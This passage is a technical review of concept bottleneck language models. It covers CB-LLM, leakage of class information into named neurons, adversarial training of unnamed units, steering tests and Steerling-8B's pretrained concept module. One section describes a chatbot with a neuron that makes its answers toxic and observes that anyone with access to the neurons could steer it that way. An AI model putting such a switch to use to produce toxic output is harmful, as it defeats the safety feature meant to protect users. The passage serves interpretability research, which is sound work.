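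Random concepts can work even without any labels. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for a layer whose weights are random numbers that nobody has trained. Let the hidden state have *d* entries and the random layer *k* neurons. A linear classifier on the hidden state has weights *w*, and a second linear classifier on the random layer tries to reproduce its output. The expected squared error is at most

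λ × (1 − *k*/*d*) × ‖*w*‖², if *k* is smaller than *d*

0, otherwise

where λ measures how widely the hidden states are spread along their main direction. The random layer only mixes the *d* entries. Once it has at least *d* neurons, the mixing loses nothing, and the final layer can undo it. With fewer neurons some error can remain, but its upper limit falls steadily as *k* grows.

CB-LLM uses 248 concepts for Yelp and 476 for DBpedia, equal to 32% and 62% of the 768 entries in RoBERTa-base's hidden state. De Santis, Tong and colleagues cite studies of image models in which random words worked as well as real concepts once the list had about half as many entries as the hidden state. The theorem assumes a linear layer, so it does not exactly cover CB-LLM, which removes negative activations and penalises the final weights. But it shows why high accuracy with several hundred concepts is weak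 evidence that any of their neurons represents the concept it is named after.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues therefore suggest comparing models only when they use equally few concepts. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

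At an NEC of 5, each class depends on five concepts on average, so the classifier can use far less of a random layer's output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random layer scored 67.6% and VLG-CBM scored 88.6%. On ImageNet with one backbone, the scores were 18.0% and 59.7%, respectively.

The limit does not always work so well. With a backbone already trained on birds, the random layer reached 68.9% on the 200 species at an NEC of 5. That is below VLG-CBM's 75.8% but above the 53.5% of the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which has named concepts. The backbone's hidden state already separates the species, so five random mixtures of it carry a lot of information. The same concern applies to CB-LLM, whose backbone is trained on labels that contain the class.

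The nonsense test on VLG-CBM reveals a second gap. A limit of five neurons controls leakage that is spread thinly across many neurons, but not leakage that the labels have concentrated in a few, because the final layer needs only one neuron if that neuron has learned to detect the class. Srivastava and colleagues presented VLG-CBM to demonstrate the limit, but the model's own labels were tied to classes, so it had this concentrated leakage.

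A low NEC still makes explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions changed. In VLG-CBM, trained for an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed, compared with 49% in the label-free model without a limit and 81% and 98% in two other image models. A list of the top five concepts can therefore leave out much of what decided the class. The CB-LLM paper prints such lists for its text classifiers, which were trained with a fixed sparsity penalty rather than for a set NEC.

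An NEC of 5 is a severe limit for a classifier with two classes, however. It would leave the Yelp model at most ten of its 248 concepts, far too few for businesses from restaurants to banks. De Santis, Tong and colleagues instead measure the number of contributing concepts, which is how many concepts it takes on average to cover 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class. Under this measure, a model can keep a large vocabulary and use only a few concepts from it for each text. The researchers concede that even limiting this number does not eliminate leakage, since models with random words as concepts are still much more accurate than guessing.

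### Measuring leakage against true concept values

Researchers can measure leakage directly when they know which concepts are present. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two scores. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the class than its true value does. Inter-concept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do. If "Amazing flavors" and "Overpriced" rarely activate together although many reviews express both, the inter-concept score should show it.

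In an image experiment with one training run, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the class from the image. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the concepts also cause the prediction.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) focuses on the concepts least relevant to the class. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values, then adds further concepts in order of relevance. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, those values contain information beyond what the concepts' names describe. The score is zero if the predicted values never do better, and a value near 1 means that they leak information about the class.

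*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure, but it was tested mainly on synthetic data. CB-LLM's own labels do not help with any of these methods, because after ACC they already contain the class. Comparing the neurons with these supposed true values would therefore find little or no extra information in the neurons.

Another check is to intervene on a neuron by replacing its value with the correct one. If the neuron carries only its concept, this should improve predictions or leave them unchanged. If the final layer relies on other information in the value, the replacement removes that information and accuracy may fall, as it did in the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues with too little weight on the concepts. In CT-CBM, correcting the concepts raised accuracy on news and film genres by a little over one point, which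 is evidence against heavy reliance on leaked information, at least on those two datasets.

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests for leakage in a model that diagnoses acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous failure of the lungs. Joint and sequential training gave almost equal accuracy, 69% and 68%, and both reached 79% with extra concepts from a language model. This suggests that joint training added little leakage. It doesn't show that the neurons are free of leakage, because the digits experiment found leakage with sequential training too.

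Setting all the concepts to their correct values raised the accuracy of the two versions to 96% and 100%. Neurons that carry only their named concepts, combined with a good list of concepts, could produce this increase, but so could concept labels that reveal the diagnosis. The same ambiguity would arise in CB-LLM if ACC's labels replaced its activations, because those labels reveal the class and would give nearly perfect predictions. A fair intervention test needs concept labels from people or models that judge each concept without knowing the class.

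### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for class leakage is to label every concept without looking at the class. This lowered VLG-CBM's accuracy on the bird photographs to 69.1% with five contributing concepts, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. De Santis, Tong and colleagues also estimate that labelling all of ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one GPU.

Their own method is cheaper. It takes candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the black-box model and has GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, name each one. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept, at a cost of about $0.14. Half of the images activate the matching autoencoder feature and half do not, and both halves are balanced across the classes. With five contributing concepts, the resulting model scored 73.7% on the birds and 72.2% on ImageNet, 3 to 4 points below the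 ordinary networks. With ten or more, nonsense names did about as well as real ones on the birds, so the method reduces leakage only if the number of contributing concepts is kept small.

A similar approach should work for text. Llama 3 8B made 248,000 judgements to label 1,000 Yelp reviews for all 248 concepts. With the same number of judgements, it could label 1,000 reviews chosen for each concept, half with high ACS scores and half with low ones, drawn equally from positive and negative reviews. Rare concepts would then have enough examples, and a negative review that praises the food could count as praise. The labels would still contain mistakes. On the bird images, GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels only 69% of the time when given 25 images at once, although the human labels are also unreliable.

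Leaving out ACC adds no computing time, but it lowers CB-LLM's accuracy and leaves ACS's mistakes uncorrected. Atlas has no classification task, and Madsen and colleagues label its passages without reference to any class. Its labels therefore can't leak class information, though they can still be wrong or missing.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the training goal instead. Ordinary training requires only that the concept can be predicted from the neuron, so a neuron that also carries the class meets the requirement. The paper's Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add the reverse requirement, that the neuron's value can be predicted from the concept. Any extra information in the neuron makes this harder, so the loss discourages it. The method depends on good labels. If ACC supplied them, a neuron that followed both the concept and the class would satisfy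 both requirements. Where the list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage should also lower accuracy, because the leaked information was making up for the missing concepts.

Yes-or-no concept values limit how much each neuron can carry, but they can greatly reduce accuracy. De Santis, Bich and colleagues found that a plain bottleneck with such values classified only 12% of requests to an assistant correctly. *Chat-CBM* (2025) drops the numerical values and gives a frozen language model only the names of the active concepts. The paper argues that this stops the classifier from using the values as stand-ins for the class. However, a large model then has to run for every prediction, and the selection of names can still leak information about the class. If the concept layer had learned from ACC's labels, most names on the list would come from one class. The paper's automatic interventions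 on datasets without concept labels have a similar weakness, because the assistant model that edits the concepts is given the correct class.

A text generator needs an unnamed channel for information its named neurons don't cover, but adding one doesn't by itself keep that information out of the named neurons. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed neuron in their experiment with three facts. It did not reliably pick up the missing fact, and in some runs it held information about the other two. The missing fact could still be predicted from the named neurons with a score of about 0.69, compared with 0.75 before, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

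## Text generation with a few named concepts and an unnamed channel

Leakage puts extra information into the named neurons. A text generator can also have the opposite fault, where the unnamed channel carries the named concepts and the model generates text without using its concept neurons. CB-LLM trains its generator with an extra procedure meant to prevent this.

### Why a generator can ignore its concepts

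Sun and colleagues built the generator on Llama 3 8B, which chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. The version trained on AG News has four concept neurons, for world, sports, business and technology news. Because four such values cannot determine the next word, Sun and colleagues placed a layer of unnamed units beside the concept neurons. Both layers receive the backbone's hidden state, and the final layer reads them together:

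logit of a token = sum of (concept activation × weight) + sum of (unnamed activation × weight)

Since the unnamed units receive the same hidden state, they can represent the subject too. If they indicate that a story is about tennis, the final layer can predict "serve" and "set" from them and give the "sports" neuron weights close to zero. Changing that neuron's value would then have almost no effect on the text, even though it would still be active in every sports story and a reader would naturally assume it was why the model writes about sport.

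### Training the two channels

Sun and colleagues train everything together on one combined loss:

total loss = *L*(concept) + *L*(token) + λ × *R*(*W*) + *L*(detection) + *L*(entropy)

*L*(concept) is the cross-entropy between the concept neurons' activations and the text's correct label. It trains the "sports" neuron to be the most active of the four in sports stories. *L*(token) is the cross-entropy for the actual next token, the usual language-model loss. *R*(*W*) is the elastic net penalty that CB-LLM's classifier also uses. Here it applies to the weights between the concept neurons and the tokens, so that each concept connects to fewer tokens.

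The penalty does not apply to the weights of the unnamed units. If both channels could pass the final layer the information that a story is about sport, using the unnamed one would incur a smaller penalty, so the penalty may make the problem slightly worse.

The last two terms are there to close that route. During training, a linear classifier reads the unnamed units and tries to predict the concept. *L*(detection) is its cross-entropy, and reducing it makes the classifier more accurate. *L*(entropy) trains the unnamed units to defeat the classifier. If *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the *k* concepts, then

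*L*(entropy) = average of (*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

With four concepts, this is 0 when the classifier is certain and falls to its minimum of −1.39 when the classifier gives each concept 25%. Whenever the classifier finds a pattern that reveals the subject, training changes the unnamed units to hide that pattern. This is called adversarial training, and the classifier is the adversary. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier once training ends. The whole procedure takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B.

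If the unnamed units no longer indicate the subject, the final layer has to get it from the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues say the procedure ensures that the unnamed layer contains no information about the concepts, but one linear classifier's failure to detect them does not guarantee that.

### What the adversary can miss

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much information survives this kind of training. They trained small networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting whether the mood was positive, while an adversary tried to detect the author's race, gender or age group. The adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to detect race from its output. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7%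 on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Without an adversary, the new classifier had reached 64.5%, so adversarial training removed some of the information. It removed very little in the other two tests, where accuracy fell from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age. Larger adversaries and multiple adversaries helped, but none removed all of the information. These networks were small and predated large language models, but their adversaries had a hidden layer and could detect more complicated patterns than the linear adversary in CB-LLM.

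Suppose two unnamed units can each be +1 or −1, and four equally common kinds of story use them like this (the example is invented):

| Subject | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | +1 | +1 | "goal" |
| Sport | −1 | −1 | "match" |
| Business | +1 | −1 | "shares" |
| Business | −1 | +1 | "profit" |

The subject is sport when the two units agree and business when they differ. Each unit is +1 in half of the stories on each subject, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy assigns each subject a probability of 50%. *L*(entropy) is then at its minimum, even though the two units together determine the subject.

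CB-LLM's final layer can use this pattern even though it is linear, because it chooses among many words rather than between two subjects. For example, the logit for "goal" could be 3 × (unit 1 + unit 2) and the logit for "match" the negative of that, with "shares" and "profit" defined in the same way from unit 1 − unit 2. When both units are +1, "goal" gets a logit of 6 and a probability of 99.5%. The layer then gives every story a word that suits its subject without using any concept neuron. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows more generally that a linear layer that chooses among several outputs can recover a concept that a linear classifier cannot detect.

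It is unclear whether training would produce such a pattern. *LEACE* (2023), which gives an exact formula for removing everything a linear classifier could detect, leaves open whether networks would learn to hide the information in non-linear form. A stronger adversary helps only partly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) could protect a concept from particular non-linear classifiers, but not from other kinds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a method with a proof that covers non-linear classifiers under stated conditions on the data. One of its tests removes gender from the BERT representations used to predict people's professions.

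Completely removing concept information from the unnamed units would also harm a generator. Suppose the next word in a story is the surname of the tennis player Lindsay Davenport. Unnamed units that help predict "Davenport" would likely also reveal that the story is about sport. If they could not, the model would have to write sports news from four concept values and whatever is common to all news. *LEACE* found that deleting part-of-speech information from language models greatly raised their perplexity, while deleting a random part of the same size had little or no effect. In CB-LLM, the token loss and the entropy loss conflict, which probably leads to a compromise in which the unnamed units still hold part of the concept.

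To find out how much information the unnamed units hold, someone would have to train a new classifier on them after the model is finished, as Elazar and Goldberg did with their own models. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) treats this test as the minimum, since there is evidence that the information is gone only if the classifier keeps training on the frozen representation and still fails. Sun and colleagues evaluate concept detection, steering and fluency, but do not run this test. Other researchers could, because the weights are public in the *cbllm-generation* repository on Hugging Face.

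The channels can also be separated without an adversary. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built models with up to three billion parameters that generate amino-acid sequences. These models also needed an unnamed channel, which was kept separate from the concepts by a loss that pushes the two channels' vectors towards right angles. Setting a concept changed the intended property of the protein about three times as much as it did in the comparison models. This loss doesn't guarantee separation either, because it can be possible to infer a lot about one vector from another even when they are at right angles.

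### The concepts are the datasets' own classes

CB-LLM's Yelp classifier has 248 concepts, but its Yelp generator has only two, "negative" and "positive", so a user can steer it towards a negative review but not towards one that complains about the price. Sun and colleagues used each dataset's class labels as the generator's concepts, which gives two for SST2 and Yelp, four for AG News and fourteen for DBpedia. They say ACS, the similarity scoring used for their classifier, could supply other concept labels, but they don't test this in the published experiments.

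An advantage of the small set is that each concept is a class, with labels that come from the dataset and don't depend on embeddings or ACC. This avoids the problem of class information hidden in the concept labels. Detection is also easy to check by counting how often the most active concept neuron matches the text's label. It matched for 96.4% of the texts on SST2, 98.6% on Yelp, 94.4% on AG News and 99.2% on DBpedia, all within 0.6 points of the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to classify the same texts.

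The neurons also respond to context. When the model reads "zero complaints" in a review, its sentiment neurons stay neutral at "zero" and indicate a strongly positive review at "complaints", even though that word is normally negative.

### The steering test

For each target class, Sun and colleagues set the class's neuron to 100 and all other concept neurons to 0, then generate 100-token samples without a prompt. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier predicts the class of each sample, and the steerability score is the share of samples assigned to the target class.

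| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| With adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The chance success rate is one divided by the number of classes if each class gets the same number of samples, even when the unsteered model writes mostly about one subject. With four classes, for example, a model that always wrote sports news would succeed on the quarter of samples meant to be about sports and fail on the rest.

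Adversarial training improved the score on all four datasets, by 0.25 to 0.55, which is good evidence that it works, regardless of what it leaves in the unnamed units. It matters most on DBpedia, where the model trained without it missed the target in about four out of five samples.

Sun and colleagues describe the scores without adversarial training as "close to the random generation", but this fits only SST2, where the model scored 0.57 against a chance level of 0.50. The score was well above chance on Yelp, twice chance on AG News, and three times chance on DBpedia. Most of these models used their concept neurons to some extent, but too little for a user to control the text.

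The same comparison shows that a concept neuron can track its concept almost perfectly and still have little influence on what the model writes. Without adversarial training, the neurons classified DBpedia texts slightly more accurately than with it (99.3% compared with 99.2%), but steering with them mostly failed.

### How a fixed activation changes the text

Steering in CB-LLM is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the weight from the "sports" neuron to the word "coach" is 0.05. At an activation of 100, the neuron adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to the logit of "coach", which multiplies the odds of that word against an unaffected word by *e*⁵, or about 148. If the weight were only 0.001, the odds would rise by about 10%, too little to change the subject. (Both weights are invented.)

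Because the activation stays at 100, the intervention adds to each word's score its own fixed amount at every position, favoring sports words regardless of the preceding text. Context still affects the output because, once the model has written "coach", the backbone processes that word along with the rest, and the unnamed units help to continue the sentence. Sun and colleagues list the ten tokens with the largest weights for each neuron, leaving out meaningless ones, and describe them as closely related to the concepts.

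A fixed list of word bonuses works well for topics, which have their own vocabulary. It works less well for sentiment, which can depend on how words combine, as in "zero complaints", which is praise. The neuron can detect that phrase in existing text, but during steering it cannot make "complaints" more likely after "zero" and less likely elsewhere. Yet the score on Yelp is the highest of the four datasets. Perhaps words such as "delicious" and "rude" are enough to convey a review's sentiment, whereas SST2's sentences are short and more varied.

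The value of 100 is probably far above what the neurons reach by themselves. With 14 concepts, the correct concept already has a probability above 99.9% when its neuron leads all the others by 10, so a larger lead barely reduces the concept loss. In a purely linear final layer, a large value only makes the bonuses larger, but this can still push the model towards the same few words.

Results with other backbones vary. Llama 2 13B (2023) scored 0.86 on SST2, 0.93 on Yelp, 0.90 on AG News and 0.89 on DBpedia, while Mistral 7B (2023) scored 0.82, 0.83, 0.62 and 0.85 on the same datasets. On AG News, about two in five samples were therefore in the wrong class with Mistral, compared with one in ten with Llama 2. Sun and colleagues don't report results for either model without adversarial training, so the Llama 3 8B results are the only evidence of how much the adversary contributes.

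### Can the judge be trusted?

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, ran Sun and colleagues' own test script on the published Yelp model and got exactly the reported 0.950, but another of their results raises doubts about the RoBERTa judge. They trained a different generator on Llama 3 8B and steered it in a way that ruined its text, giving a perplexity of 432 compared with 17 for a working method. The judge still gave the ruined text a score of 0.916, while a second classifier gave it 0.500, which is chance level.

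Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the judge's tendency to label broken text positive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also correctly labeled 83% of the texts meant to be negative. Some words with the intended sentiment may have survived in the broken text, and the judge may have based its labels on those. In either case, unreadable text can get a steerability score above 0.9, so the score needs to be considered together with a measure of fluency.

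### Fluency

Sun and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which here shows how unlikely the generated sentences are under the original Llama 3 8B. A perplexity of 13 means that, on average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 13 equally likely ones.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |
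| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| CB-LLM with adversarial training | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |

CB-LLM's perplexity is almost twice as high as the baseline's on Yelp (13.03 versus 6.62), 46% higher on AG News and 37% higher on SST2, but 9% lower on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues call this similar, arguing that perplexity can quickly rise to around 500 when sentences stop being fluent. None of these values is close to 500, which is reasonable evidence that CB-LLM's text is still fluent. But it doesn't show that the text is as fluent as the baseline's, and the gap on Yelp is not negligible.

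The bottleneck also raised perplexity with Llama 2 13B on all four datasets, most of all on SST2, where it rose from 31.29 to 78.86. With Mistral 7B, perplexity rose on three datasets, and DBpedia was again the exception. Perplexity increased in ten of the twelve comparisons overall, so the bottleneck probably does reduce fluency, at least on short reviews and news.

The adversary accounts for little of this difference in perplexity outside SST2. On the other three datasets, adding it raised perplexity by 2% to 7%, and most of the difference on Yelp and AG News was present without it. On SST2, adding it nearly doubled perplexity, from 59.19 to 116.22. SST2 also had the least training text (the other three had 100,000 samples each), and its sentences are often fragments of reviews that would be hard for any model to predict.

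Perplexity is also a limited measure. Dull or repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict, and Llama 3 8B may assign lower perplexity to text from a model built on Llama 3 8B. More importantly, the published description of the fluency test mentions no intervention on the concept neurons. If the samples were unsteered, the table doesn't show how well the model writes with a concept neuron set to 100.

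### The missing comparison with ordinary control

Sun and colleagues' results table lists the black-box model's steerability as "No". An ordinary model has no named neuron to set, but people can still get a negative review from it by asking in a prompt. A developer can also put a class word such as "negative" before each training text, then start generation with that word. The second method needs no extra labels, because CB-LLM trains on the same ones.

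Bing and Shao compare their concept bottleneck model with CTRL, a 2019 design that learns from texts that begin with a label. Both used the same mid-sized GPT-2 backbone and had to control four attributes at once. On combinations of attributes missing from the training data, CTRL averaged 65.3% accuracy and the concept bottleneck model averaged 59.5%. Bing and Shao's model is not CB-LLM, but the result is evidence that black-box models can be steered. The case for CB-LLM would have to rest on letting a reader see the concept's value at each token and how heavily it weighs on each word, which a prefix cannot do.

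### A chatbot that detects toxic requests

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B into a chatbot with four concept neurons, using two public datasets of toxic and ordinary conversations. One neuron activates when the user's request is harmless and another when it is harmful. Setting the third neuron makes the answer benign, and setting the fourth makes it toxic. The model marks a harmful request token by token, so a reader can see which words triggered the detection.

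Detection was correct for 99.96% of test requests, and the steerability score was 0.9137. If the judge was right, about one steered answer in twelve did not come out as intended. Sun and colleagues report a single steering score for both directions, so it is unclear how often a harmful request still led to a harmful answer when the benign neuron was active, which is the rate that matters most for a safety feature.

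The detection result is nearly perfect, which may mean the test was easy. If most harmful requests came from one dataset and most harmless ones from the other, the neurons could separate them by style or format. A better test would use disguised harmful requests, or ones on subjects absent from both datasets. It would also help to know how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests, and how it compares with a model with ordinary safety training.

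Detection alone doesn't block anything. Someone has to set the answer neurons or write a rule that sets them whenever the "harmful" neuron activates. To give the fourth neuron its meaning, Sun and colleagues also had to train the model on toxic answers, so it can write them on demand. Their conference slides show the chatbot steered toward such answers, with a note that this is only to demonstrate control. Anyone with access to the neurons could do the same, so this design suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

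### Controlling several attributes at once

CB-LLM's generators steer one attribute at a time, either the subject of a news story or the sentiment of a review. *Gated Concept Adapters*, the classifier with concepts at several depths, leaves the generation of longer text to future work. Bing and Shao went further with reviews that vary in sentiment, tense, type of cuisine and a writing style labelled male or female, giving 40 combinations. Some of these never occur in training, so the model has to combine attributes that appeared only separately.

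Their model represents each attribute by a list of 32 numbers instead of a single neuron, and a small classifier predicts the attribute from the list. The four lists together form a code that adjusts the hidden states in every layer of the generator. Those hidden states carry all the other information needed to generate the text, so they take the place of CB-LLM's unnamed units. A reader can no longer work out how much a concept contributed to each word, because many layers lie between the code and the output.

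Each attribute has 32 numbers, and it isn't obvious how to set them. One approach is to search for a code that the model's own classifiers label as the target, for example "negative, past tense, bar". The search finds such codes, but the text they produce is useless. On combinations from the training data, accuracy was between 41% and 47% for four backbones, where guessing would average 42.5%. One sample meant to be a negative review of a bar consisted of the words "class", "kids" and "special" repeated over and over.

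The reason is that the classifiers accept codes that never occur in training. Bing and Shao found that these codes lie three to seven times as far from the codes of real reviews as codes that work do. In a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model (2024), these codes changed the hidden states about 40 times as strongly as the code of a real review did. Penalising distant codes during the search raised accuracy to 57% with GPT-2 and 53% with Llama, which supports this explanation.

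Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler method. They trained a very small network to predict the average code of the training reviews with a given combination of attributes, and used that average. When half of all combinations were missing from training, accuracy on the missing ones was 56% to 70%, depending on the backbone. These figures are averages across attributes, and accuracy differed widely between attributes. In a test with one unseen combination, the Llama model got the sentiment right in 98% of its samples, the tense in 75% and the cuisine in 65%. For the GPT-2 version, a language model rated 20 samples from each method and classed all 20 as fluent with the average code and none with the search.

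With the same mid-sized GPT-2 backbone, the best published method was about six points more accurate than Bing and Shao's model, but its text had roughly three times the perplexity. On the single-attribute Yelp test with Llama 3 8B, Bing and Shao's model scored 0.964 and CB-LLM scored 0.950. This lead is small, and it was measured with the judge that gave ruined text a score of 0.916.

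## Pretraining a language model around tens of thousands of concepts

Steerling-8B was trained with its 33,732 named concepts from the first step of pretraining, whereas CB-LLM's generators gained theirs only in fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues argue that pretraining shapes a model's representations from the start, while fine-tuning can only rearrange them. The measurements in their technical report are the developer's own, but others can check them because the weights are public.

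### Filling in blanks

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in blanks. Training replaces a random share of a text's tokens with a blank symbol, and the model has to restore them from the tokens that remain:

*L*(token) = average over the blanks of −log *P*(original token | text with blanks)

The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. It starts with a blank block and predicts a token for each position, but keeps only the prediction it is most confident about. It then predicts the rest again with that token in place, and repeats this until the block is full. Each token can depend on everything in its own block, including later tokens, and on all earlier blocks. Finished blocks don't change, so the model can store and reuse its calculations for them, much as a left-to-right model does.

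Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words, and a diffusion model predicts several words together. Replacing a word in the prompt with the blank symbol also lets them estimate how much that word mattered. An ordinary model is never trained on text with a word missing, so its output after a deletion may only reflect an unfamiliar input. Blanks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training. The concept module doesn't need diffusion, and the team also attached it to left-to-right models for comparison.

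### Splitting the hidden state

At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers, which Steerling-8B's concept module splits into three parts:

*h*(known) = *k*₁*K*₁ + *k*₂*K*₂ + … , over 33,732 named concepts

*h*(unknown) = *u*₁*U*₁ + *u*₂*U*₂ + … , over 101,196 concepts without names

*h*(residual) = *h* − *h*(known) − *h*(unknown)

Each *k* is the activation of a concept neuron, a number between 0 and 1 that the module computes from *h*. Each *K* is that concept's embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels, so training alone determines what they respond to. From mid-training on, the module uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each position.

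If *W*(*y*) is the final layer's list of weights for token *y*, the token's logit is the sum of three dot products:

logit of *y* = *h*(known) · *W*(*y*) + *h*(unknown) · *W*(*y*) + *h*(residual) · *W*(*y*)

The known term splits further into one contribution per concept, *k* × (*K* · *W*(*y*)). If a tennis concept has an activation of 0.8 and the dot product of its embedding with the weights for "serve" is 2, it adds 1.6 to the logit of "serve". (These numbers are invented.)

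This sum is exact, but so is the sum for almost any split. If someone picked 33,732 random vectors in an ordinary language model and called whatever they didn't account for the residual, the three terms would still add up to the logit. Madsen and colleagues note that the three parts in Steerling-8B always add up to *h*. The final layer therefore gives the same logits as if it had read *h* directly. The module shows how a logit divides among the parts, but it doesn't stop information from bypassing the named concepts. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts match their names, and both depend on training.

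*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter Guide Labs design. Its module had only the known and unknown parts, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared this design with one that included a residual, using models with 1.5 billion parameters, and decided to keep the residual. Without it, the loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, where guessing gives 25%.

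All the unknown embeddings are mixtures of the same 256 directions, which saves memory. But 256 directions are too few to reproduce everything in a hidden state with thousands of entries, and this is one likely reason for the loss of accuracy.

Guide Labs reports that deleting the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results can both be right. Guide Labs randomly deleted parts of the residual during training, so the model was already trained to work without them, and answering multiple-choice questions may depend less on the residual than predicting every token of a text does.

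### The four losses

Pretraining minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights. One is *L*(token), which the module computes after putting the parts back together.

*L*(concept) trains the concept neurons on the Atlas labels. Because each label covers a whole chunk, the module combines a concept's activations at all the blanks in it:

*k*(chunk) = 1 − (1 − *k* at blank 1) × (1 − *k* at blank 2) × …

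If the activations were independent probabilities, *k*(chunk) would be the chance that the concept appears at least once. With three blanks and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.856. One strong activation is enough to make *k*(chunk) high, so the activations for tokens unrelated to the concept can stay near zero. The loss is the cross-entropy between *k*(chunk) and the label, which is 1 or 0.

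Under this rule, a neuron can match its label by activating at the right token, but also by activating weakly at every blank. For example, a hundred blanks with an activation of 0.03 each give a *k*(chunk) of 0.95.

Missing labels also cause a problem, because the formula for *L*(concept) counts them as "no", unlike the losses for the Atlas annotator. Training therefore pushes a concept's neuron towards zero on any passage where the annotator missed that concept.

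*L*(reconstruction) trains the unknown concepts to cover what the named ones leave out. Their target is

*h* − (the known part, built from the Atlas labels)

and the loss is the squared difference between this target and *h*(unknown). A smaller difference leaves less for the residual.

*L*(independence) discourages the unknown part from repeating information in the known part. For every pair of entries, one from each part, it measures how strongly the two rise and fall together across the blanks in a batch, then sums the squares of these measurements. Like the linear adversary in CB-LLM, it detects only linear relationships.

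*L*(token) can also affect the concept neurons, which creates the same risk of leakage as joint training does in C³M. To limit this, the module at first builds the known part from the Atlas labels instead of the neurons' own activations, so that *L*(token) has no influence on those activations. The probability of using the labels starts at 1, falls to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining, and reaches 0 at the end of mid-training, which adds 150 billion tokens after pretraining. A user's text comes without labels, so the finished model has to use the neurons' activations.

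In a test at 1.5 billion parameters, letting the probability fall to 0 during pretraining did not affect accuracy, but the concepts matched their names less well. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name, and the average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. The labels therefore help to tie each embedding to its name. The test is weaker evidence about leakage, because a concept can promote the right words while its activation also carries other information.

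### How much of a prediction comes from named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each logit comes from concepts rather than the residual. They call this the concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the absolute value of one of the three dot products. Suppose the known concepts contribute 2.1 to the logit of a word, the unknown concepts 3.4 and the residual 0.5. The concept contribution is 5.5 / 6.0 = 0.92, but the known concepts, which have names, account for only 2.1 / 6.0 = 0.35. If the known concepts contributed 0.1 to the logit and the unknown concepts 5.4, the concept contribution would still be 0.92.

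The average for the Steerling-8B base model is 0.876. Guide Labs reported an earlier version of this figure in its February announcement, where over 84% of the contribution came from the concept module. Both numbers combine named and unnamed concepts, and the results tables in the technical report don't separate the two. A model could therefore average 0.876 whether it relied mostly on its named concepts or barely used them.

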